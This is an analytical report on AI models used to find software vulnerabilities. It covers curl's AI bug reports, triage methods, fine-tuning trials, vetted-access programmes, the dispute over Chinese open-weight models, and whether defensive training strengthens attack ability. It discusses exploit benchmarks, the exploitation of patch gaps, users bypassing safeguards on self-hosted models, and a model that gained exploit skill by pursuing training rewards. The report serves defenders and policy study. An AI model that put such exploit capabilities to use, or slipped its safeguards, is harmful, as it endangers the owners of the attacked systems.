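The reports have also made curl safer. AI scanners led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), and the October release came with 24 published vulnerabilities. So maintainers can't simply ignore AI-written reports.

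The current difficulty is that AI tools report ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
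| Completely wrong | 1 |

Precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if other bugs count too. The one completely wrong report proposed a change that would have introduced the flaw it described. The 11% is low partly because curl had recently begun to reject flaws that are very unlikely to affect anyone. Even so, 80% of these reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of all vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Stenberg says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

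Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, keeping only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix the minor flaws, and accepts that attackers get slightly longer to exploit them. The project still pays no rewards, and its disclosure policy asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-written text.

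Stenberg's slides list more than two dozen other projects under similar pressure, including Firefox, Django, Python and the Linux kernel. The AI Cyber Challenge took only a few points off for wrong submissions, but a volunteer spends an evening checking each false report.

### Demanding proof

The strictest filter accepts a report only if it includes an input that triggers the flaw. Wang and colleagues' crash counts show how well this screens out invented flaws, but the filter also discards real flaws that are hard to trigger.

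GPT-5 had the best result in the 2025 tests, 22%, even with a description of each flaw. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for two-thirds of the benchmark. Newer models do much better. noze reports that the open-weight GLM-5.1 had reached 68.7% on the benchmark's public leaderboard by August 2026.

If a model could prove the same share of the 40 real reports in the example, the team would get 27 reports with proof and almost no false ones. The other 13 real reports would be mixed in with the 498 false alarms, and the team would have to read all 511 to find them or accept missing them.

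The losses are mainly in certain kinds of flaw. CyberGym relies on sanitizers, which detect memory errors, so a missing permission check would never count as proved. A tester can demonstrate such a flaw by, for example, logging in as one user and opening another's record, but this requires a running application and a rule about who may see which records.

Proving that a flaw exists also doesn't show that it matters. Anthropic's reports to curl included inputs that reproduced the problems, but most of the problems were ordinary bugs. Stenberg says AI tools often find odd combinations of options that no real program would use.

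A team can rank reports by the strength of their proof without rejecting the unproven ones. The guide to tokenfuzz, a fuzzing tool, tells users to keep genuine concerns with weak crash evidence in a separate folder. OpenAI's Codex Security tool similarly sorts findings first by reading the code, and can then run the program to resolve the doubtful ones.

### Asking another model

Having a model judge a report just by reading it takes less work than proving the flaw exists, and it works for any type of flaw. The software company Elastic does this with reports from its bug bounty programme. The model rejects about 70% of them, and the system tries to reproduce the rest on a separate machine. The 70% figure measures how much work the model saves, but it is little evidence of its accuracy, because nobody tries to reproduce the rejected reports and some of them may be real.

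A judge is most useful when its mistakes differ from the detector's, but language models often make the same mistakes. Feiglin and Dar found that the models they tested tended to be right or wrong about the same items. In shmulc's trial, every model flagged a dangerous command in a test server that never reaches customers, and every model dismissed an unsafe file-loading method that has its own CVE. Both mistakes came from not knowing how people use the software, so another model reading the same code would probably repeat them.

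The judging stage that clearbluejar added to AISLE's scanner shortened the list of findings, but a test on one known flaw can't show how many real flaws such a stage discards.

### Scanning first

A team can also run a conventional scanner first and have the model judge only its alerts. The model then reads far less code and, as in Tantular, can't add findings of its own. SASTBench, which simulates this arrangement, is the largest test of it, and 2025 models did poorly. Newer open models did well enough in shmulc's small sample to make this approach worth trying again.

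Any vulnerability the scanner misses never reaches the model. SASTBench can't measure how many are missed, because its real vulnerabilities come from the CVE catalogue and the scanner may not have flagged them.

### Fine-tuning for triage

Fine-tuning has the least direct evidence of the four remedies. In a master's thesis, *Evaluating and Fine-Tuning Large Language Model for Code Vulnerability Detection*, Konno (2025) trained Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 on vulnerable and repaired code in six languages. Training lowered both the false-positive rate and the share of flaws missed, so the model had not simply learned to flag less code. However, the thesis covers only four types of weakness, and the model's task was to classify code rather than judge a scanner's alerts.

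In a side experiment, Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers on three-quarters of SASTBench to see whether superficial differences gave away which items came from CVEs and which from the scanner. The best, a small neural network, had an MCC of 0.26 on the remaining projects. Feiglin and Dar call this limited success, but it beats every language model in their table, even though the network couldn't explore the code. They didn't test a language model fine-tuned for triage, but one trained on the same data could learn the same shortcut and appear better at triage than it is.

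A company's own archive of past alerts may be better training material. The real and false examples would come from the same scanner, so a model couldn't tell them apart by their source, and the engineers' verdicts would reflect how the company uses its software. The archive would also contain the engineers' mistakes, including real flaws that somebody dismissed at the end of a long list.

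## What adaptation demands of an organisation

An organisation that wants a model to check its code can use a general open-weight model unchanged, use one that somebody else has fine-tuned, or fine-tune its own. It can also apply for vetted access to a hosted model, whose developer relaxes the limits on security work for customers it has checked. With any of these options, the organisation needs a way to test the model and people who can judge its reports. To fine-tune a model, it also needs training data, and few organisations have much of it.

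### Flaws to train on and flaws to test with

A useful training example contains the vulnerable code, its repaired version and a correct explanation of the cause. An organisation's own repairs are especially useful because they reflect its programming languages, libraries and habits. But supervised fine-tuning usually takes thousands of examples, and filtering removes many candidates. Symbiotic Security kept 4,811 of about 20,000 examples. Cantina used reinforcement learning instead and trained on only 50 vulnerabilities. A firm that has fixed only 40 vulnerabilities would have to train mostly on public data, some of which is wrongly labelled.

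Those 40 flaws are more useful as a private test set. The firm should keep them out of any training, pair each one with its repaired version, and add ordinary safe code to reveal false alarms. Released models are unlikely to have seen private code, so a good score is unlikely to come from memorisation. The firm can use the same test to compare all the options, so it is worth building even if the firm never trains a model.

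The size of the test limits what it can show. If a model finds half of n flaws, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The margin of error on a model's detection rate is 15 percentage points either way when the model is tested on 40 flaws, and 5 points when it is tested on 400. A small firm with only 40 flaws can recognise a model that misses nearly everything, but it can't tell whether a model that finds 55% of them is better than one that finds 45%.

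### Machines and people

Published projects have trained models on hardware ranging from one gaming graphics card to the 256 GPUs used for OpenAegis. Symbiotic needed only a desktop machine, but reinforcement learning takes more computing power, and Cisco and Team Atlanta each used eight data-centre GPUs for models of 3 billion parameters or fewer.

Running a large model can take more hardware than training a small one. Nohl's laptop ran a 35-billion-parameter model, but KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) says that GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, presumably for a heavily compressed copy.

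Somebody also has to prepare the data, run the training and diagnose failures, and not every security engineer has these skills. Other engineers have to know the code well enough to judge the reports, and any time they spend preparing training data leaves less for reading those reports.

### A trial at a Swedish security company

Advenica makes cryptographic and network-separation products for governments and companies. It was interested in local models because sending sensitive or classified code to a cloud service is risky. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Müller-Uri and Pykälistö, 2026) describes a trial that two Lund University students ran at the company, on a scale a small team could manage. They fine-tuned five open-weight models to classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not.

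The students trained on PrimeVul, not on Advenica's own code. They restricted the dataset to seven types of memory flaw and cleaned it, which cut the vulnerable functions in the training set from 4,862 to 1,683. They added three safe functions for each vulnerable one. Everything had to fit on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so they used models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. They trained these with a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to four bits each. Preparing the data took longer than they expected, which left time for only two rounds of training.

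Fewer than 1% of the functions in the test were vulnerable. These are the results for prompts without examples:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, fine-tuned | 7.2% | 43.1% | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 5.6% | 43.5% | 0.100 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 6.0% | 20.6% | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, fine-tuned | 5.2% | 37.8% | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.9% | 66.8% | 0.073 |
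| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 73.9% | 0.071 |
| CodeLlama 7B, before training | 0.8% | 91.9% | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Four of the five fine-tuned models beat both hosted models on F1, but the test put the hosted models at a disadvantage. Every model had to answer within 30 tokens, which left no room to reason first, and only the fine-tuned models had trained on functions from the same dataset. The hosted models still found more of the flaws, but they also raised more false alarms. Opus 4.7 raised about 25 for each real flaw, compared with 13 for CodeLlama. Newer versions have since replaced both hosted models.

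Training clearly changed the local models. Before training, CodeLlama labelled almost everything vulnerable, and DeepSeek Coder answered every question with a single punctuation mark. Afterwards, the five models gave only one badly formed answer in the whole evaluation. It is less clear how much they learned about flaws. Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer than safe ones, so a model could score somewhat better by flagging long functions. The students also did not report results on pairs of flawed and repaired code.

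Müller-Uri and Pykälistö conclude that the local models are not suitable for real-world use. They say the models catch 10% to 12% of vulnerabilities, but those figures are F1 scores, not recall, and CodeLlama caught 43%. Their conclusion still holds, because an engineer would have to read about 14 of CodeLlama's reports to find one real flaw, and the model would miss more than half of the flaws. Results from detectors such as OpenVul, which reason before they answer, suggest that a better training recipe would improve performance. A team making its first attempt with public data and one graphics card should expect performance closer to the Lund result.

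### When the next base model arrives

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, as SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026) reported, and released the weights two weeks later. In Z.ai's own tests, according to KIberblick, the CyberGym score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. (These scores are not comparable with the lower ones that Yang and colleagues measured in a different scaffold.)

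A team that began to fine-tune GLM-5.2 in June could have finished just as GLM-5.3, a better base model, appeared. Its fine-tune would still work as well as before, but the alternative would now be an untuned GLM-5.3, which the team would not need to train.

In a hypothetical project, preparing data and tests takes 400 hours, training and checking take another 80, and the fine-tuned model saves 40 hours of reading false alarms each month. The project would take 12 months to save as many hours as were spent on it. If, after three months, a new base model offered the same saving without training, the fine-tune would have saved 120 hours for 480 hours of work. Gaps of two or three months between base model releases do occur.

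Choosing a different base model can also bring much of the gain that training would. On CyberGym, OpenAegis outscored its base model, and Kimi K2.7, without any special training, outscored that same base model by more than three-quarters as much.

The trained weights can't be reused with a new model, because LoRA's small matrices have to match the dimensions of the matrices they modify and were trained to correct one particular model's behaviour. The training examples, the private test set and the scaffold can be reused, although some prompts will need changes and the old examples may be too easy for a stronger model. In the invented project, a second round of training would take only 80 hours and save that much time within two months. An organisation therefore risks least if it puts most of its effort into data and tests, and treats each set of trained weights as temporary.

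Users of hosted models can switch more easily. When Anthropic replaced Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 during Müller-Uri and Pykälistö's work, they switched without losing time. But users of hosted models can't always choose when to switch. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised for security, from its API on 1 February 2027. The owner of a local model can keep the old version running until a new one passes the private test.

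### Vetted access to hosted models

Anthropic and OpenAI let ordinary customers use their general models to review code and patch known flaws. Vetted access matters when the work resembles an attack, as it does when an engineer asks for proof that a flaw is exploitable. The main terms come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, OpenAI's guide to its Daybreak programme, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*:

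| | Anthropic | OpenAI Daybreak | Google Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Anyone for Defense Access; organisations only for two higher tiers | Anyone for the Blue tier; organisations only for Red | Organisations, through their Google Cloud contacts |
| What approval brings | Fewer blocks on security work, including with Mythos models | Fewer refusals; Red adds specialised security models | Early access to Google's security models |
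| Security conditions | Multi-factor login and weekly replacement of access keys, with more for higher tiers | A physical security key for individuals | Background checks on the organisation and phishing-resistant login |
| Serving customers | Separate approval for each service | Only through a separate partner programme | No sharing or resale of access |

OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, refuse as much for customers on the basic Blue tier as for everyone else. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and for its Red Team tier in two weeks, though Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand. It reviews top-tier applications with the US government.

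Cost need not rule these models out. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which the company aims to use up within six months of September 2026. Priority goes to water and electricity companies, local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor model access.

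Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered up to $100 million in credits to selected organisations. Once those ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At roughly ten tokens per line, reading a 100,000-line program once would cost about $25. An audit would cost several times that, because a model rereads files and writes long notes as it works.

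Some customers can get a model's findings without direct access to the model. Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). For each finding, the service gives the type of weakness, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix that a person must approve. Google restricts its security models to Fairwind, which had more than 650 partners at launch, but any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender, Google's scaffold for finding and fixing flaws, with publicly available models.

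Flynn (2026), announcing Fairwind in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, argued that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and leave teams to build their own tooling. This describes small models fairly, but it fits the largest open ones less well. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* gives Google's restricted model a CyberGym score of 86.2%, less than two points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. Both are the developers' own results, and CyberGym doesn't test repairs. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had published no false-positive or patch-acceptance rates for the previous version. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4 Carbon, which also went first to vetted defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities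 in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*).

None of these programmes removes the original reason for working in-house. Anthropic normally keeps data from verified customers to watch for misuse. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. Approval for Daybreak doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from retaining data. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

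### The dispute over Chinese base models

An organisation that prefers an open-weight model will probably find that the strongest candidates are Chinese. OpenAegis, apex-flash-1, OpenVul and VulnLLM-R all start from Chinese models, but Antares starts from an American model and SecFix-V3 from a French one.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China warned against this dependence. Their report compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs expect models to be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

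The chairs give Cursor, a popular coding tool, as an example. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Cursor's maker built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that the public learned this only after an outside developer identified the base model. A security team that adopts somebody else's fine-tune should therefore ask which model it started from. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials" that would make this information standard.

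They also worry that licence terms or access could change. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and China has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that this threatens the next version more than the current one for a team that runs its own copy. GLM-5.3's licence allows local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Only companies with annual revenue above $10 billion that offer the model to outsiders as a service need a security review.

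Running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, as the committees accept, but it does not change how the model behaves. Their report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This matters to a team that uses a model to write patches, and an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem unless its prompts included such topics.

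The main reasons to use these models are price and control. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About…* (2026), a WIRED article republished by ChinaTechNews.com, notes that companies could use GLM-5.3 to look for hidden bugs on their own hardware, often for much less than a hosted model costs. The House chairs say that no American open-weight model offers the same mix of price and performance. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American one ranked tenth in the comparison the chairs used, behind six Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the aim of policy is to spare companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

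Critics on each side question the other's motives. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, said companies will ignore security to save money at the start. Chinese industry experts quoted by the state-run newspaper Global Times in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the inquiry political and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

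A CNBC report quoted on Slashdot in July explained that US companies may use Chinese models, although some government departments have banned them. The committee chairs recommend keeping the models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If that became law, the effort of replacing a model would depend on how deeply a company had built it into its systems. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost at once. A code-review tool with its own scaffold and test set should be among the easier uses to switch.

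### A firm with one security engineer

The hypothetical fine-tuning project would take three months of this engineer's working time, and the firm would have too few flaws of its own to train on or to measure a modest improvement. The firm should start with a general model. If customers' contracts allow the firm to send code to an outside provider, a hosted model is the simplest choice. The firm could get Defense Access if the engineer runs into refusals, but it would have to keep up with changes to the conditions. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived access keys at that tier.

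If the code has to stay inside the firm, the next option is an untuned local model in a free scaffold, which may run on a good laptop. Antares-1B is small enough to try when the engineer already suspects a particular type of weakness. The firm would need far better hardware for apex-flash-1. Whatever it chooses, it should start with one important part of the code and stop scanning when there are more reports than the engineer can read.

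### A bank with its own code and hardware

A bank can afford a server that runs the largest open-weight models, and it probably has years of scanner alerts with engineers' verdicts attached. It should first run an untuned model in a good scaffold on a private test of several hundred cases. Fine-tuning makes sense if the test shows a recurring mistake that better prompts and tools don't fix. Sorting the bank's own alerts is a good first task to fine-tune for, because a wrong verdict is easier to catch than a wrong patch.

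Apex-flash-1 suits a bank's problems better than most of the released fine-tunes because its training concentrated on access control and accounting errors. The bank should compare it with its base model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the private test, because Cantina's results don't show which is more accurate. A bank in the United States should also keep a second base model from another country ready, in case the House chairs' proposal for critical infrastructure becomes law and covers this use.

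Vetted access can still help with code that isn't secret. Banks depend on a lot of open-source software, which a hosted model can examine while a local model examines the payment system. Smaller banks are on OpenAI's priority list for subsidies, and Google gives priority to financial networks.

### A security vendor

A vendor can spread the cost of training over all its customers. If the hypothetical fine-tune saved 40 hours a month at each of 50 customers, the total savings would equal the 480 hours in about a week. A vendor also sees far more flaws than any one customer does, although it would need permission to train on them. Customers who can't send code outside their organisation may pay for a model that runs on their own machines, and Symbiotic is aiming SecFix-V3 at this market.

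Vetted access suits vendors less well, because most of the terms cover only an organisation's internal work. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that the security company ArmorCode joined Anthropic's programme in August 2026 so that its own research and engineering teams could use the models. Under Anthropic's current rules, a vendor needs separate approval for each service it sells, and its customers may receive only finished results. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. OpenAI runs a partner programme for vendors that build its models into their products.

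Many vendors will use both kinds of model, a hosted one for customers who allow it and a local one for those who don't. That doubles the testing, because each new release of either model has to pass the vendor's private tests before customers get it. A vendor that sells to the US government would also have to be able to name the base model behind every product, and to replace it if Congress adopts the chairs' ban.

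## Whether training for defence also strengthens attack

A model that a bank trains to find flaws in its payment system can also look for flaws in other people's systems. If the bank doesn't release the weights, attackers would have to steal them to benefit from the training. Publishing the weights, as happened with OpenAegis and apex-flash-1, makes the model available to everyone, including attackers. People disagree about how much this helps attackers and whether it helps defenders more.

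### The arguments over release

Critics of open release argue that attackers and defenders both have to start by finding a flaw and proving that it is real. Training that improves this work helps both, and nobody can recall downloaded weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. They work for Anthropic, whose hosted models compete with GLM-5.3.

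OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar warning three days after Z.ai announced the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that he wrote that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI is also a competitor, but government testers, who sell no models, share the central concern. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts.

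Providers also can't watch or block attackers who run their own copy of a model. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June 2026 that people on Russian-language hacking forums were already discussing how to use GLM-5.2.

Supporters of open release reply that attackers already have capable models, so withholding another one mainly hurts defenders. For example, a bank that can't send its code to a provider can't use a better hosted model. Z.ai made this case when it announced GLM-5.3, writing that "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," as quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offers to scan open-source projects. Those are the developer's own numbers, and curl's experience is a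 reason to ask how many of the flaws the maintainers accepted.

Recent events have not settled the argument. In autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its weights came out there was little public evidence of much change. "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word. He now expects an expensive period of repairs across the software industry.

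A rise in disclosures is weak evidence for either side because disclosures also rise when defenders search harder. Lambert doesn't trace the October flaws to open models. Axios also quotes Jason Baker, a security consultant, who said in June that many of the AI-written attacks seen in use were still poor and that few criminals had the skill to use the models at scale.

### Which skills attackers can use

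The tasks that a defender might train a model to do are not equally useful to an attacker.

| Task | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Knows what to repair | Knows where to attack |
| Proving it | Rules out a false alarm | Rules out a dead end |
| Exploiting it | Learns how serious it is | The attack itself |
| Patching | Removes the flaw | Little direct benefit |
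| Refactoring | Removes a whole class of flaw | Little direct benefit |
| Triage | Has fewer reports to read | Can sort leads, but needs only one good one |

Patching and refactoring are the skills that favour defenders most. Someone who repairs the contact-card parser has to make sure it still reads ordinary cards correctly, while an attacker has no reason to care whether it works afterwards. Triage also matters more to defenders because they have to deal with every real flaw, whereas an attacker can pursue the most promising reports and ignore hundreds of doubtful ones.

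*CyberDualEval* (2026) divides security work at similar points. This benchmark splits each of 430 tasks into three phases that researchers can score separately. The model first explains the flaw and its cause, then writes a proof of concept, and finally writes an exploit, which turns the flaw into an outcome such as unauthorised access. The benchmark measures whether a model agrees to help and, on a smaller checked set, whether its work is correct. Both matter because a model that agrees to write an exploit but always gets it wrong adds little danger.

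The work needed to turn a proof into an attack depends on the flaw. An input that crashes the contact-card parser proves that the overrun exists, but turning a crash into control of the computer can take a lot more work. An access-control mistake may take almost no extra work, because a tester who opens another customer's record to prove the flaw has done what a thief would do. Most of the flaws that Cantina used to train apex-flash-1 were of this type. A rule that allowed models to prove flaws but not exploit them would therefore work better for memory errors than for missing permission checks.

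A patch can help an attacker because it shows where the old version was weak. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update. That is a reason to deliver patches faster, but it doesn't mean that a model trained to write patches has learned to attack.

Benchmark scores support the idea that proving that a flaw exists and exploiting it are related but separate skills. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about equally good at triggering known flaws, scoring 84.5% and 83.6% on CyberGym. The gap was much wider on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-writing tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293 in six hours and GLM-5.3 solved 130.

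### What changed between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how security training affects attack ability. According to Z.ai's model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text. The two models are therefore the same size. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

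The table below gives Z.ai's results on three security tests and two general ones. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage a model reaches between a known flaw and a working exploit. DeepSWE tests software engineering, and AutomationBench tests general work by agents. The last column compares odds, meaning the share solved divided by the share unsolved. Odds are fairer than a ratio of scores because a model that already scores 77% can't double its score.

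| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 4.0 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 of 869 | 130 of 869 | 3.7 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2% | 48.2% | 2.6 |

The exploitation scores rose most, although Z.ai said its aim was to find flaws. The company says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Critics of open release can reasonably cite this as a sign that training a model to find flaws may also make it better at exploiting them.

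But Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 to do long programming jobs, and the model's odds of success on the two general tests more than doubled. Writing an exploit is also a long programming job, so a model that got better at planning, testing and recovering from mistakes would probably write more exploits even if it had learned nothing new about security. The general gains don't explain the whole rise in exploitation odds, which was larger, but odds on different tests are only roughly comparable.

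The training may also have rewarded attacks directly. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai did not intend such a large rise on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 improved by "pursuing available rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities". If some training tasks rewarded working exploits, the model got better at attacking because it practised attacking. Z.ai has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check whether any tasks did this.

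For these reasons, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of defensive training. The part of the training that Axios describes, finding vulnerabilities, is useful to both attackers and defenders. The results don't show whether Z.ai also trained for patching, refactoring or triage, or what such training contributed.

Z.ai's notes explain how it tested GLM-5.3 but not always how it obtained GLM-5.2's scores. There is less reason to doubt the ExploitBench baseline, because British and American government testers also reported 24% for GLM-5.2.

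Z.ai was briefly cautious about the new abilities. It used the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and releasing the weights for safety testing, and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai acknowledged that after release it could not control how people used or changed the model. The model's Hugging Face page now shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Many of those downloads may be repeats, but nobody could realistically withdraw that many copies.

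### Models that researchers trained to attack

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous a determined user could make them. Its paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes training gpt-oss on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level for cybersecurity. That result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

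This approach gives a useful upper limit. If deliberate training for attack leaves a model below some level of danger, training it to write patches is unlikely to push it above that level. But the limit applies only to one starting model and to the training methods OpenAI tried. Newer open-weight models are much stronger than gpt-oss, and o3 is no longer a demanding comparison, so the 2025 result is little help in judging whether to release a fine-tune of GLM-5.3.

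In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues at Cisco (2026) fine-tuned a much smaller open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters, on examples of exploits for known flaws. Its exploits then scored more than 42.5% higher for quality, and with a simple filter on its answers it rivalled some hosted models. However, another language model gave the scores, so they don't show how often the exploits worked.

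The Cisco study supports the worry that specialised attack training doesn't require a huge model. It can't show that defensive training has the same effect, because the training examples were of attacks. The study also weakens the case for restricting defensive fine-tunes, since an attacker who can train a model doesn't need to start with someone else's patch-writing model.

### The missing experiment

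No published study seems to have trained a model on defensive tasks alone and measured its ability to attack before and after. Comparing OpenAegis with its base model can't isolate the effect of the patching examples, because Yang and colleagues also trained OpenAegis to prove that flaws exist. The comparison also can't show whether the model became better at exploitation, because CyberGym only tests whether a model can cause a crash.

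In the experiment, researchers would train one copy of an open-weight model only on patching, refactoring and triage, a second on finding and proving flaws, and a third on the same amount of ordinary programming with no security content. They would then run the same attack tests on all three copies and the original model, using the same scaffold.

The most important comparison is with the programming copy. If the defensive copy gained no more attack ability than the programming copy, defensive training would be no more worrying than any other training that makes a model better at code. If it gained clearly more, defensive training would carry a risk of its own. The results from the copy trained to find and prove flaws would show how much of that risk comes from skills that attackers and defenders share.

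Researchers would also have to distinguish greater attack ability from fewer refusals. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses, so a trained model might complete more attack tasks only because it refuses fewer of them. CyberDualEval helps here because it measures compliance and correctness separately.

A small test could miss the effect. The checked part of CyberDualEval has 190 analysis phases, 125 proofs of concept and 86 exploits. If two models each succeed about half the time on 86 tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is:

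1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 86) ≈ 15 percentage points

If defensive training raised the exploit success rate by five points, the test would probably not detect it. Using ExploitGym's 869 tasks would reduce the margin of error to about five points. Comparing the models task by task would also help, as would training each copy more than once, since two runs of the same recipe can produce different models.

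Training a model to write patches seems likely to make it somewhat better at attack, because it has to understand the cause of a flaw before it can repair it. The effect is probably smaller than that of training it to find flaws, since writing patches is mostly practice in keeping a program working. A developer could test this with little extra effort during a project that trains a model to write patches, such as the Gemma work by Lbath and colleagues, because the original and trained versions already exist.

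### How far open models trail hosted ones

The argument that attackers already have capable models depends on how good the available ones are. In July 2026, AISI used two kinds of test to estimate that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind the best hosted models.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a compiled program does. They ranged from tasks for someone with general technical knowledge to eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

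The other test was "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network, that the model has to attack from start to finish. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hosted models even when it was new. The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes the best open model better than DeepSeek's.

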